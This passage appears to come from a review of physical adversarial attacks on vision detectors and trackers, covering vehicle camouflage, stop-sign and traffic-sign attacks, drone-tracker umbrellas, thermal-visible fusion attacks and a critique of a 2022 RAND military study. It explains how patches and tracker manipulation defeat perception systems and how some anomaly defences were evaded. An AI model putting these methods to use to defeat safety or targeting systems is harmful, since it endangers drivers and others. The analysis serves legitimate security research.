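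Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, identify another reason vehicle camouflage fails outside the simulator. The standard method optimizes a pattern's average result over many views, but a pattern with a good average can still fail badly from a few angles or in certain light. If a pattern hides a truck 90% of the time from nine directions and never from a tenth, its average is 81%, but a drone circling the truck will eventually see it from the tenth. Lou and colleagues search for the worst views and improve the pattern for those. They report that this reduced average precision by a further 6.6% in digital tests and 6.1% in physical ones, compared with the best rival method.

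### Why the results disagree

The physical tests vary so much that a simple count of successes and failures would be misleading.

| Test | What the researchers filmed | View | Physical control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three full-size cars with printed paper | Balcony at 40 m, drone at 60 m | None |
| Yan and colleagues | One person in printed clothes | Drone, height not given | None reported |
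| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models with printed patches | Equivalent to about 12 to 49 m | None |
| Liang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Scale-model cars with printed patterns | Close range | Ordinary paint or other computed patterns |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* | Model vehicles under a projector | Smartphone | Not comparable with a printed pattern |

The sharpest disagreement is between Du and colleagues, whose patches cut a detector's confidence by 25% to 80%, and Shrestha and colleagues, who found almost no effect. Some of the gap could come from how they measured success. If a patch lowers a car's score from 0.95 to 0.57, Du and colleagues would record a 40% reduction, while Shrestha and colleagues would record a failed attack because the detector still reports the car. But the measure can't explain all of the gap, because confidence in Shrestha and colleagues'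 photographs fell by an average of 0.024, and most of that drop came from a single camera position.

Range does not obviously explain the difference either. Du and colleagues worked at 40 to 60 m with a patch about a quarter of the area of Shrestha and colleagues' panel, yet had the stronger effect. Their cameras may have recorded more detail, since height alone does not determine resolution. Their attack was also easier, because each patch had to fool only one detector at one known site. Shrestha and colleagues' patch had to work against two models at once, in many scenes, and within tighter limits on its colours and design.

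The age of the model probably matters, but newer models are not always harder to fool. Du and colleagues note that earlier patches made for YOLOv2 transferred poorly to YOLOv3, which finds small objects better. In Yan and colleagues' digital tests, however, the 2018 detector YOLOv3 resisted the clothing pattern better than YOLOv8 did. Replacing an old detector may therefore not solve an army's problem, and an attacker's results against YOLOv3 may not apply to the detectors on the enemy's current aircraft.

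The choice of measure can reverse a finding within one study. Woo and Lee tested whether it helps to include simulated rain, fog and snow when computing a patch. They conclude that it does not, because patches computed without weather reduced the detector's confidence more. But when measured by average precision, the patches computed with weather were stronger in all six comparisons.

A more decisive trial would involve repeated flights over the same full-size vehicle under three conditions, with its roof bare, covered by a random print, and covered by a computed print of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a success rate of 12% from zero would take about 100 usable pairs of pictures. Distinguishing a computed pattern from a random one that also works some of the time would take more pairs.

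## Tests on complete perception systems

If a detector misses a target in one video frame, a tracker can make up for the miss. A thermal camera may also still find the target, and an operator can lower the confidence threshold or mark the target again. But an attacker can aim at any of these safeguards too. A few studies have measured how whole systems perform under attack, mostly with cars and consumer drones.

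### How often the detector has to fail

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) argue in a RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, that video favours the defender. If a pattern defeats the detector in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. They think this is enough for well-designed software to follow the vehicle.

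If an adversarial attack works in a fraction $p$ of frames and the camera records $f$ frames a second, the average time between detections is $1/[f(1-p)]$, and the chance of no detection in $T$ seconds is $p^{fT}$. For $p = 0.99$ and $f = 30$, that chance is 74% over one second and 5% over ten. Repeated frames therefore weaken the attack more against a reconnaissance drone that watches a road for minutes than against an attack drone that has a second or two to find a target.

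A single detection may also achieve nothing, because trackers usually ignore brief detections as likely false alarms. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, give recommended settings for 30-frame video. The tracker starts to follow an object after 6 detections in a row and drops it after 60 misses in a row. If each frame is an independent trial, the average wait for a run of $r$ events that each have probability $q$ is

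$$\frac{1-q^r}{(1-q)\,q^r} \text{ frames}$$

which gives the following times.

| Frames in which the attack works | Average time between detections | Average time to lose a tracked vehicle | Average time to start tracking a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 seconds | 2 billion years | 4 seconds |
| 90% | 0.3 seconds | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| 99% | 3.3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,000 years |

With these settings, a pattern that works in 99% of frames would keep a new vehicle off the tracker almost indefinitely, even though the detector finds it every 3.3 seconds. The RAND conclusion holds only for a different kind of tracker, one that stores isolated detections and checks whether later ones fit the same path. Such a tracker would probably also follow more false alarms. The effect also depends on whether the tracker was already following the vehicle when the pattern took effect. A pattern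 that works in 90% of frames would take about three minutes to break an existing track, but could then prevent a new one for hours.

### When frames fail together

The 3.3-second figure and the table both assume that frames fail independently, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note. Neighbouring frames are usually too similar to fail independently. If a drone flies past a truck at 15 m/s from 100 m away, its viewing angle changes by only about 0.3° between frames. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to test patches in reconstructed scenes, lists the factors that determine whether a fixed patch works, including the camera's path and the target's pose, distance and apparent size. Nearly all of these are the same in neighbouring frames.

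If frames instead succeed or fail together in blocks lasting $\tau$ seconds, the average time between detected blocks is $\tau/(1-p)$. One-second blocks raise this average from 3.3 to 100 seconds, and the chance of ten seconds without a detection from 5% to 90%. In the extreme case, where the pattern works or fails for a whole flight, the detector never finds the truck on 99% of flights.

Correlated failures of the attack make detections rarer but much more useful to the defender. When the attack fails for a one-second block, the detector finds the vehicle in 30 frames in a row, which is plenty to start a track. Independent failures at the same rate would almost never produce six detections in a row.

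Real patterns seem to fall in between. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical attacks on video flickered, coming close to the attacker's goal in some frames and failing in others. They suggest treating the flicker as a warning sign. But success can also depend heavily on distance, which changes slowly. In the stop-sign tests described below, one attack made the detector YOLOv5 miss the sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 m, compared with about half for an ordinary sign. Between 5 and 15 m, the same attack never made it miss the sign.

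An attacker can try to make an attack work for longer. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) computed printed textures over whole camera paths, and the textures also worked along paths not used in the computation. The targets were models that recognise or anticipate actions in video, so the result may not carry over to vehicle detectors.

### Attacks on the tracker

At the settings above, an attacker who simply hides a tracked object must fool the detector for 60 frames in a row before the tracker drops the object. Jia and colleagues found a much easier method, which exploits the tracker's prediction of where the object will be next. Their patch removes the detector's box around a vehicle and creates another slightly to one side. The tracker assigns the false box to the vehicle, calculates a sideways speed from it, and predicts the wrong position for the next frame. When the attack stops, the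 detector finds the real vehicle again, but the tracker treats it as a new object, which needs six detections before it is tracked. The false track can last another two seconds.

This attack took an average of two or three frames on 20 driving clips. Attacking three frames worked nearly every time, while simply hiding the object worked at most 25% of the time. Jia and colleagues edited the clips digitally, so they did not show that a printed pattern could place the false box precisely enough. *PapMOT* (2025) used printed patches in pedestrian scenes and reports that they disrupted a tracker's ability to match objects from one frame to the next.

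### Simulated cars

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a self-driving car run the sign. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 m to 4 m away, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then put those miss rates into a driving simulator that included a tracker, a route planner and speed control.

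In tests of five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, the car never passed the stop line. Even under attack, the tracker always picked up the stop sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

The most successful attack made YOLOv2 miss the sign 71% of the time, but this figure overstates the gap between model and system. It is an average over nine distance ranges, including those beyond 20 m, where YOLOv2 could not detect even an ordinary sign. By the same average, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

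Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car brakes and approaches a sign. A car can't stop in time if it first detects the sign inside its minimum braking distance, so they computed patterns only for longer distances. They also gave small sign sizes more weight, where earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally. A car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small, with the number at apparent size $s$ proportional to $1/s^2$. The table shows how often the car passed the stop line.

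| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

YOLOv5's average miss rate rose only from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the car went from always stopping to never stopping. The average was a poor guide because it weighted all distances equally, although misses affected whether the car stopped only at some of them.

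The original attacks did succeed in some settings. With gentler braking and trackers that drop an object after five or six missed frames, the original YOLOv5 attack made the car pass the line in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph. An existing adversarial T-shirt, also tested with YOLOv5, made the car hit the pedestrian wearing it in 60% of runs at that speed. The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, so each miss there was independent of the others. If misses had come in longer runs, the tracker would have lost the sign more easily.

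### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. To see whether such attacks work more generally, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, using two surrogate detectors to generate the patterns for each, and put the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove the cars past the signs on the roof of a car park and counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

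Two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer to other models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

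Part of the explanation may be that three of the cars stored a sign's position. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Those three cars still behaved as if the sign were there. If an approach consists of $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, then the chances of hiding a real sign and of making the car display a false one are

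$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} h_i, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-a_i)$$

where $h_i$ and $a_i$ are the success rates of the two attacks in stretch $i$. With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding works 3% of the time and the false sign 97%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this formula to their own measurements on research detectors, one white-box hiding attack fell from 57% to 7%. Another, which had succeeded in 87% of frames, fell to 45%.

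The memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and two attacks fooled a car that had it. The test speed of 5 mph also favoured the cars. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it had about five times as many frames in which to detect the sign. The formula, like the RAND figure, treats failures as independent. If a pattern tends to work or fail throughout a car's approach, hiding a sign is easier than the formula implies, and making the car detect a false one is harder.

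Military software that marks every detected vehicle on a map would similarly favor decoys over hiding patterns, because a decoy would need to work only once, while a hiding pattern would have to work for as long as a drone was watching. Human review reduces this advantage, since it catches false alarms better than misses.

### Commercial drones

Some consumer drones follow a person the user marks on a screen. Their trackers compare each new frame with the first picture of the target, much as a drone with last-mile targeting does. The tracker draws a box around the target, and the drone keeps its distance by holding that box at a constant size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked this control with a printed umbrella that makes the tracker draw its box around only a small part of the pattern. An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the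 box shrinks to half the proper width, the drone has to halve its distance to restore it, and it continues to approach as long as the box keeps shrinking.

They chose this goal partly because an operator can undo a simpler attack. If the drone merely loses its target, the operator can mark the target again. But if the drone comes within reach of a net gun, it may be caught before the operator can correct the error.

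The first physical tests used research trackers that the attackers knew completely. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the tracker's box returned to its original size. Both patterns designed to keep shrinking the box brought the drone within half a metre in every run, while patterns without that feature never did.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing their models.

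| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in six and within 6 m in three, with no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in six |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in eight |

This attack worked better against whole systems than against single models, the reverse of the result for traffic signs. The pattern that worked on the drones had an average success rate of only 18.2% when transferred between research trackers. One likely reason it did better on the drones is feedback, since each error brings the drone closer and makes the pattern larger in its camera. The 18.2% also averages over some very strict definitions of success, so it is not directly comparable with the figure for the drones.

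Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and its pattern resembles a standing person, so a printed photograph might have worked just as well. In digital tests with familiar people and places, photographs of the tracked person succeeded 36% of the time on average, and computed patterns of this type succeeded 34% of the time. The commercial results include no photograph for comparison. They show that three products had an exploitable weakness, but not that exploiting it requires a computed adversarial pattern.

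The researchers also tested defences that look for inconsistent tracking. One of them, which checks whether the box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would, raised an alarm in 61% of cases under the basic attack, but in only 3% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it. Another defence compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's and checks the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 89% to 52%, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66% of the time, so operators would probably learn to ignore it.

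### Thermal cameras and radar

A second type of sensor should be a stronger check, because paint mainly changes how a surface reflects visible light. A thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off, which depends on its temperature and material. Radar records reflected radio waves, and a thin layer of ink hardly affects how a steel hull reflects them. But colour has some effect on how much infrared a surface absorbs, and *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier patch that used this link to attack both visible-light and thermal cameras.

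The protection a second sensor gives depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a pattern makes the ordinary camera miss a truck 90% of the time, while the thermal camera misses it 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the truck 9% of the time. If both must detect it, the system misses it 91% of the time, slightly more often than the attacked camera alone. Armies may still prefer the stricter rule because it cuts false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, the system gives one in about 10% of them under the either-sensor rule and in 0.25% under the both-sensors rule.

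Many newer detectors merge the visible and infrared images inside one network instead of combining separate results from each. This method assumes that an object appears in the same place in both images. Zhu and colleagues targeted that assumption in September 2026. Their software adds a patch that resembles rust or dried mud to the visible image and predicts how the patch would look in infrared. It then cuts the target out of the infrared image, fills the hole, and pastes the target back a little to one side.

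Across four image sets, the attack hid 57% to 66% of targets from COMO, a detector that merges visible and infrared images. On one set, filmed from drones, it hid 64%, while a random patch hid only 3%, so covering part of the vehicle doesn't explain the result. The attack still hid more than 56% of targets in that set when COMO's confidence threshold was lowered to 0.3.

A crew could not reproduce the whole attack with paint, because paint cannot move a truck's heat image sideways. Zhu and colleagues present the shift as a model of the mismatch between two cameras that record a moving scene at slightly different times, but the crew has no control over the enemy's cameras. Without the shift, the camouflaged patch succeeded 44% of the time and a more conspicuous one 53%, which is still high for a detector with two sensors. However, the infrared half of the patch came from a model trained on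 pairs of images, and Zhu and colleagues report no trial with a real patch and a real thermal camera. They also did not test the shift alone, so some of the 64% may come from a mismatch that would confuse the detector without any patch.

Sensor fusion can fail with no attacker present. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software reclassified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. An attacker could exploit a system built like that by making it keep changing an object's label, without having to hide the object.

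Evtimov and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the deployed systems they examined, often in the code that combined the outputs of several models. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system. A captured copy is therefore more valuable, because attackers can test attacks on it.

### Cars and consumer drones as stand-ins for weapons

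The tracking drones attacked in FlyTrap have the most in common with weapons, because a drone with last-mile targeting also follows an object that a person has marked. But an attack drone is already trying to hit its target, so drawing it closer would not save a truck. The crew would need to pull the tracker's bounding box sideways or make the tracker lose the truck. The distance-pulling attack is better suited to a reconnaissance drone that follows a vehicle at a fixed distance, if the pattern can be made large enough to work from much further away than 12 m.

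The timing also differs. The person in the FlyTrap tests opened the umbrella after the drone had locked on, so the tracker's first picture did not include the pattern. A painted truck would already show its pattern at lock-on, so the tracker would be looking for the pattern itself, and bright, distinctive paint might even make the truck easier to follow. A crew could imitate the umbrella by unrolling a printed sheet after the lock, but only if they noticed the drone in time.

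Cars are a looser comparison for drones. A stop sign has a standard appearance and stays where it is, so a car can safely store its position, whereas a truck may have left by the time a drone returns. A car also approaches a sign along a predictable path, which allowed Wang, Luo and colleagues to work out the distances that mattered. Troops cannot choose a drone's path and may not know the range at which its software starts to search.

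The success rates from these tests therefore shouldn't be applied to weapons, but the calculations behind them can be. An army that recovers readable software from an enemy drone could look up how many detections start a track and how many misses end one. It could then film a painted truck along likely approach paths and measure how long each run of misses lasts.

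## A combat scenario tested by experiment: the RAND study of 2022

Zhang and colleagues at RAND started with a military problem and tested whether fooling models would solve it, whereas most attack research starts with a model and looks for ways to fool it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's head office, paid for the work, which the team finished in August 2021 and published in December 2022. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies. They may well be right, but some of their experiments support that conclusion only weakly.

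### The scenario

An American force, Blue, is looking for a valuable asset belonging to an enemy, Red. Blue has cameras, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and builds a picture from the echoes a moving radar collects. Blue's analysts can look at only a small share of this material, so AI searches each feed, another program combines the results, and people check only the positive detections.

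Red could hide the asset so that the AI never flags it, or create so many false targets that Blue's analysts waste their time on them. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, because their time and resources were limited and their sponsor preferred it. They also ruled out breaking into Blue's network, since an intruder there could do worse things than alter pixels. Red could therefore change only physical objects and its own transmissions.

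### How much Red needs to know

The first experiment measured the value of secrecy. The team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs mentioned earlier. The classifier labelled 73% of new pictures correctly. The team then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving Red a different amount of information each time. Whenever Red lacked the classifier's parameters, it had to train a surrogate model.

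| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

With ten possible labels, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Red lowered the classifier's accuracy by 65 percentage points with full knowledge and 55 with none, so lacking that knowledge reduced the effect by only about 15%. Blurring Red's training images to imitate a different sensor reduced the effect by another 2 percentage points.

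The test favored an uninformed attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that Red's surrogate may have closely resembled Blue's model. When Red had the data but not the architecture, it wrongly guessed a smaller version of the same kind of network. Mamede and colleagues tested more varied face classifiers, and attacks transferred much less well between them. Red could also edit every pixel, which the scenario rules out.

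The team tried two defences. In the first, Blue splits its training data, builds several models, and keeps spares in case Red steals the one in use. This lowered accuracy under attack. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for the full model under the same attack. The second defence, shuffling the pixels in a way Red could not copy, made the attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

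### The Jeep in the desert

For the camera experiment, the team drove a Jeep around a property in the Mojave Desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trial in more detail. The team attacked versions of Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector, that it had adapted to satellite pictures, pictures from aircraft, and drone pictures of a Humvee.

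The researchers first pasted patches into digital pictures. The table gives average precision and then recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), both on a scale from 0 to 100. These results are for the larger of two patch sizes.

| Picture | Satellite model | Aircraft model | Humvee model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5 / 12 | 45 / 62 | 71 / 77 |
| Random patch | 3 / 7 | 27 / 38 | 71 / 76 |
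| Computed patch | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 73 |

These attacks reduced precision to nearly zero for all three models. The RAND report says the same of detection, but the Humvee model's recall fell only from 77 to 73. It still drew boxes around most of the Humvees, along with many false ones. Recall here includes boxes in which the model had little confidence, so a user with a strict threshold might have missed some of these vehicles. The satellite model was poor even before the attack, with a precision of 5, compared with 28 for the winner of a public contest on the same pictures. The patch also covered 39% of each 512-by-512-pixel satellite picture.

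Next, the team printed patches, the largest 4 feet (1.2 m) square, and put them on the Jeep's roof and on the ground along its route. The two publications describe the outcome differently. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches stopped the models from outlining the Jeep correctly from a height of about 100 feet (30 m), but had no effect from higher up. In their examples, the models marked the Jeep as two objects. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, and call the printed attacks "entirely ineffective".

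Both accounts can be true, because the pattern was not meant to split the Jeep into two boxes. The split would not have hidden the Jeep either, since an analyst would still receive an alert. The team did not film the Jeep with an uncomputed pattern of the same size on its roof, so any large sheet of paper might have had the same effect. The 100-foot limit is therefore the range of a minor disturbance that may have had little to do with the computed pattern.

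### Why the printed patches failed

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main problem was scale. One patch was 160 pixels wide, and the team had computed it on satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. At that scale it would be 48 m wide, but they printed it 1.22 m wide:

$$\frac{160 \times 0.3\ \text{m}}{1.22\ \text{m}} \approx 39$$

The print was about 39 times too small in each direction. Moving the camera closer cannot correct this, because it enlarges the vehicle along with the patch. The team computed the attack for a patch that spans 160 pixels in satellite pictures, where a vehicle 4.5 m long would span 15. If the camera is close enough for the print to span 160 pixels, each pixel covers 7.6 mm and the same vehicle spans about 590.

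Further checks fit this explanation. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches produced many false detections, while a picture of a white wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, but in one digital example, changing the relative size of the patch and the scene by about 10% eliminated the effect. The team computed one patch to withstand resizing to between half and double its original size, but saw no noticeable improvement, and that range was still far too narrow to make up for a factor of 39.

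The attack was also poorly suited to hiding objects. It adjusts the patch to increase the detector's total error, and a false detection counts as an error just as a missed vehicle does. In the digital tests, the patches mostly produced clusters of false boxes and only sometimes hid nearby objects. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting such a patch on a vehicle's roof makes no practical sense, because the false boxes would mark the vehicle's position. They did it so that the Jeep would carry the patch past many different backgrounds.

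Du and colleagues avoided both problems in their trial with three cars. They computed patches that directly lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present, and pasted them into the training pictures roughly to scale. Their patches were slightly smaller than RAND's largest, yet reduced the detector's confidence from heights of 40 and 60 m, or about 130 and 200 feet. So 100 feet is not a general limit for patches of this size. But Du and colleagues computed their patches for known sites, while RAND used public pictures of other places, as an army on the move would have to.

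Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They trained each model for one to eight hours on a single graphics processor and tried only one method of attack. They think many real users will also take a public model and adapt it lightly, and they conjecture that even a better-funded attacker would struggle to make a patch that works in varied conditions.

### Radar reflectors

Ink has little effect on radar, so the radar experiment used simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar's signal straight back and appear as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide is cheap, portable and bright enough to obscure nearby objects. The team trained a detector to locate and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added the reflectors digitally.

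| Position of the reflectors | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None in the picture | 57% |
| At the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Random places | 57% |
| At the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Mean average precision counts a vehicle as correct only if the model both finds it and names its type. Some of the fall from 57% to 32% may therefore come from vehicles that the model found but misnamed, and misnaming them would not help Red hide them. Retraining reversed almost all of the drop, but the team tested the retrained model with reflectors in the same central position, and Red might respond by changing their size or arrangement. Larger reflectors could probably cover a whole scene, but they would also attract attention, and Blue could send a camera to look.

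Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI adds no weakness to radar that an enemy would exploit in practice. Red could transmit false signals to the radar, but these would also fool human analysts, so Red would have no reason to design signals that fool only the AI. Zhang and colleagues left transmitters of false signals to a separate study.

The experiment provides little evidence about computed attacks, because a reflector is a conventional device. The only computed element was the placement of three reflectors in a few pictures, and the best placement the computer found bunched them around one vehicle. The retraining result is more informative about the cheap alternatives, because it shows that conventional tricks can also stop working once the defender has trained a model on examples of them.

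### Altered speech

In the last experiment, Red alters speech before transmitting it, so that Blue's software can't identify the speaker but Red's listener can still understand the message. The team tested a speaker-identification model on Mandarin recordings of 100 people.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
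| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Cutting it by 10% made identification significantly worse, though people could not hear the difference. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that simple changes work better than a computed attack, even when the attacker knows everything about the model.

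The comparison does not support that claim. The attacker had full knowledge of a transcription model, which turns speech into text, but the team scored the attack on a speaker-identification model. The attack was designed to change the transcribed words, for example from "we plan on retreating" to "continue forward", and the team found that it could do this every time. The 70% in the table measures only how much the attack disturbed a model with a different task. An attack computed against the speaker-identification model itself might have done far better.

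The difficulty of delivering the computed attack is a stronger argument against it. When the team played an altered clip into a microphone and sent it by radio, background noise destroyed the effect. Unaltered clips also arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe, so Red might not have needed an attack.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues are more worried about speech than about cameras or radar. While they were working, other researchers published FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker identification that needs only the model's outputs. It succeeded 34% to 68% of the time when transferred to other models and 70% to 100% when played through the air, though usually in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. Zhang and colleagues write that such attacks could be approaching operational relevance. A computed attack was also difficult to tell apart from normal speech, whereas static,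 low volume and reduced sampling each left a recognisable trace in the recordings.

### From the experiments to the conclusion

The report gives three main reasons for its reassuring conclusion. Attackers need to know a great deal about the model, they have no practical way to deliver the attack, and cheaper methods often work better.

The experiments mostly contradict the first reason. Red did nearly as much damage to the small classifier with no knowledge of it as with full knowledge, and in the desert the attackers failed despite knowing the models completely. The failures in the desert and over the radio fit the second reason better, but the mistake with scale makes the desert result much less useful. The mismatched speech test is the only direct comparison for the third reason. Hartnett and colleagues note that they did not compare patches with ordinary camouflage or decoys. The claim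 about cheaper methods may be correct, but it rests mainly on general military experience.

The argument from distance also depends on which aircraft is watching. RAND's example of a realistic flight is an aircraft at 25,000 feet looking sideways at a target 250 km away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Red would need a patch at least the size of a football field to fool its camera. Through the lens used in the desert, a patch would have to be far larger to look as big from 250 km as a 4-foot patch does from 100 feet:

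$$4\ \text{ft} \times \frac{820{,}000\ \text{ft}}{100\ \text{ft}} = 32{,}800\ \text{ft} \approx 10\ \text{km}$$

A patch the size of a football field would be large enough only if the aircraft's lens had about 100 times the focal length. Even with that lens, the patch would be far too large for a mobile launcher to carry, so the sceptical argument is strong for surveillance from this distance.

It is weaker for small attack drones, which come within a few metres of their targets. But a patch that works only at close range may still not help, because a drone flying at 20 m/s crosses the last 100 feet in 1.5 seconds, and a tracker with the settings described earlier would keep following the vehicle for 2 seconds without a detection. The patch would have to work from further away or mislead the tracker in some other way, and RAND tested neither case.

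### The advice on secrecy, fusion and threat assessment

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to keep training data and model parameters secret. Their classifier experiment suggests the benefit is small, and they concede in a note that revealing design details gave Red only a minor advantage. Secrecy would still force Red to spend time and money building a surrogate model, at least until it captures a copy of the real one.

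The RAND researchers expect more from combining sensors, since a printed patch does nothing to radar or to intercepted radio traffic. They did not test a combined system, though, and they warn against a simple majority vote, because two sensors can fail at once. Suppose each of three sensors normally detects the asset 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote then finds it 90% of the time. If Red keeps its radios off, the camera and the radar must both detect it, and the rate drops to 64%. If a patch also cuts the camera's rate to 10%, the vote finds the asset only 8% of the time. A system that accepted a detection from either the camera or the radar would find it 82% of the time, but would raise more false alarms.

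The report recommends a program that keeps a running record of each object and matches new detections to it, even when the sensors identify the object differently. It also advises Blue to examine each picture at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size will probably fail at another. Both suggestions are sensible, but the team did not test either against an attacker who had prepared for them.

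For threat assessments, the report recommends asking whether Red wants to interfere with a particular mission, what it could plausibly do to the AI's output, what that would cost, and what Blue's countermeasures would cost. It also recommends that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks itself. The RAND team could not reproduce some of them and suspected that researchers had published only their best examples. Finally, the report recommends support teams that can spot an attack and update the model quickly.

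### Later work

Other researchers have cited the study as evidence that laboratory attacks may not work in practice. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites it for the general point that academic attacks are often far removed from operational conditions. Shrestha and colleagues write that their printed test, which detected no transfer from simulation, agrees in direction with the Jeep trial and with the work of Woo and Lee. But that test was inconclusive, and Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, who concluded that the threat is realistic. These papers therefore add little independent support for RAND's outdoor result.

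Van Etten (2022) raised a different objection to patches in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. Van Etten made 24 patches to disguise cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures. The patches could fool detectors, but they were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. A defender who trains a second model to look for patches might therefore find the vehicle anyway, even if Red prints its patches at the right size.

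*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes a programme to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems in realistic conditions. DARPA says that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". This position is more cautious than RAND's and fits the 2022 experiments better.

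A later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), covers some of what the first one left out, recommending that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report proposes "fog of war machines", software that would direct swarms of autonomous decoys. In the 2022 scenario, such decoys could overload the analysts who check Blue's detections. The patches in the desert study might also have been better for overloading analysts than for hiding a Jeep, since they mostly produced false detections in digital pictures.

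## Surveys and incident records from civilian machine learning

Spammers, fraudsters and malware writers have been attacking machine-learning systems for years, and the companies they target publish more about these attacks than armies do. If computing an adversarial input were the easiest way to evade a model, some of these criminals would probably be doing it.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that real attackers compute gradients. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection then holding more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk about the study, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident involving gradients.

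### Phishing pages that confused a working detector

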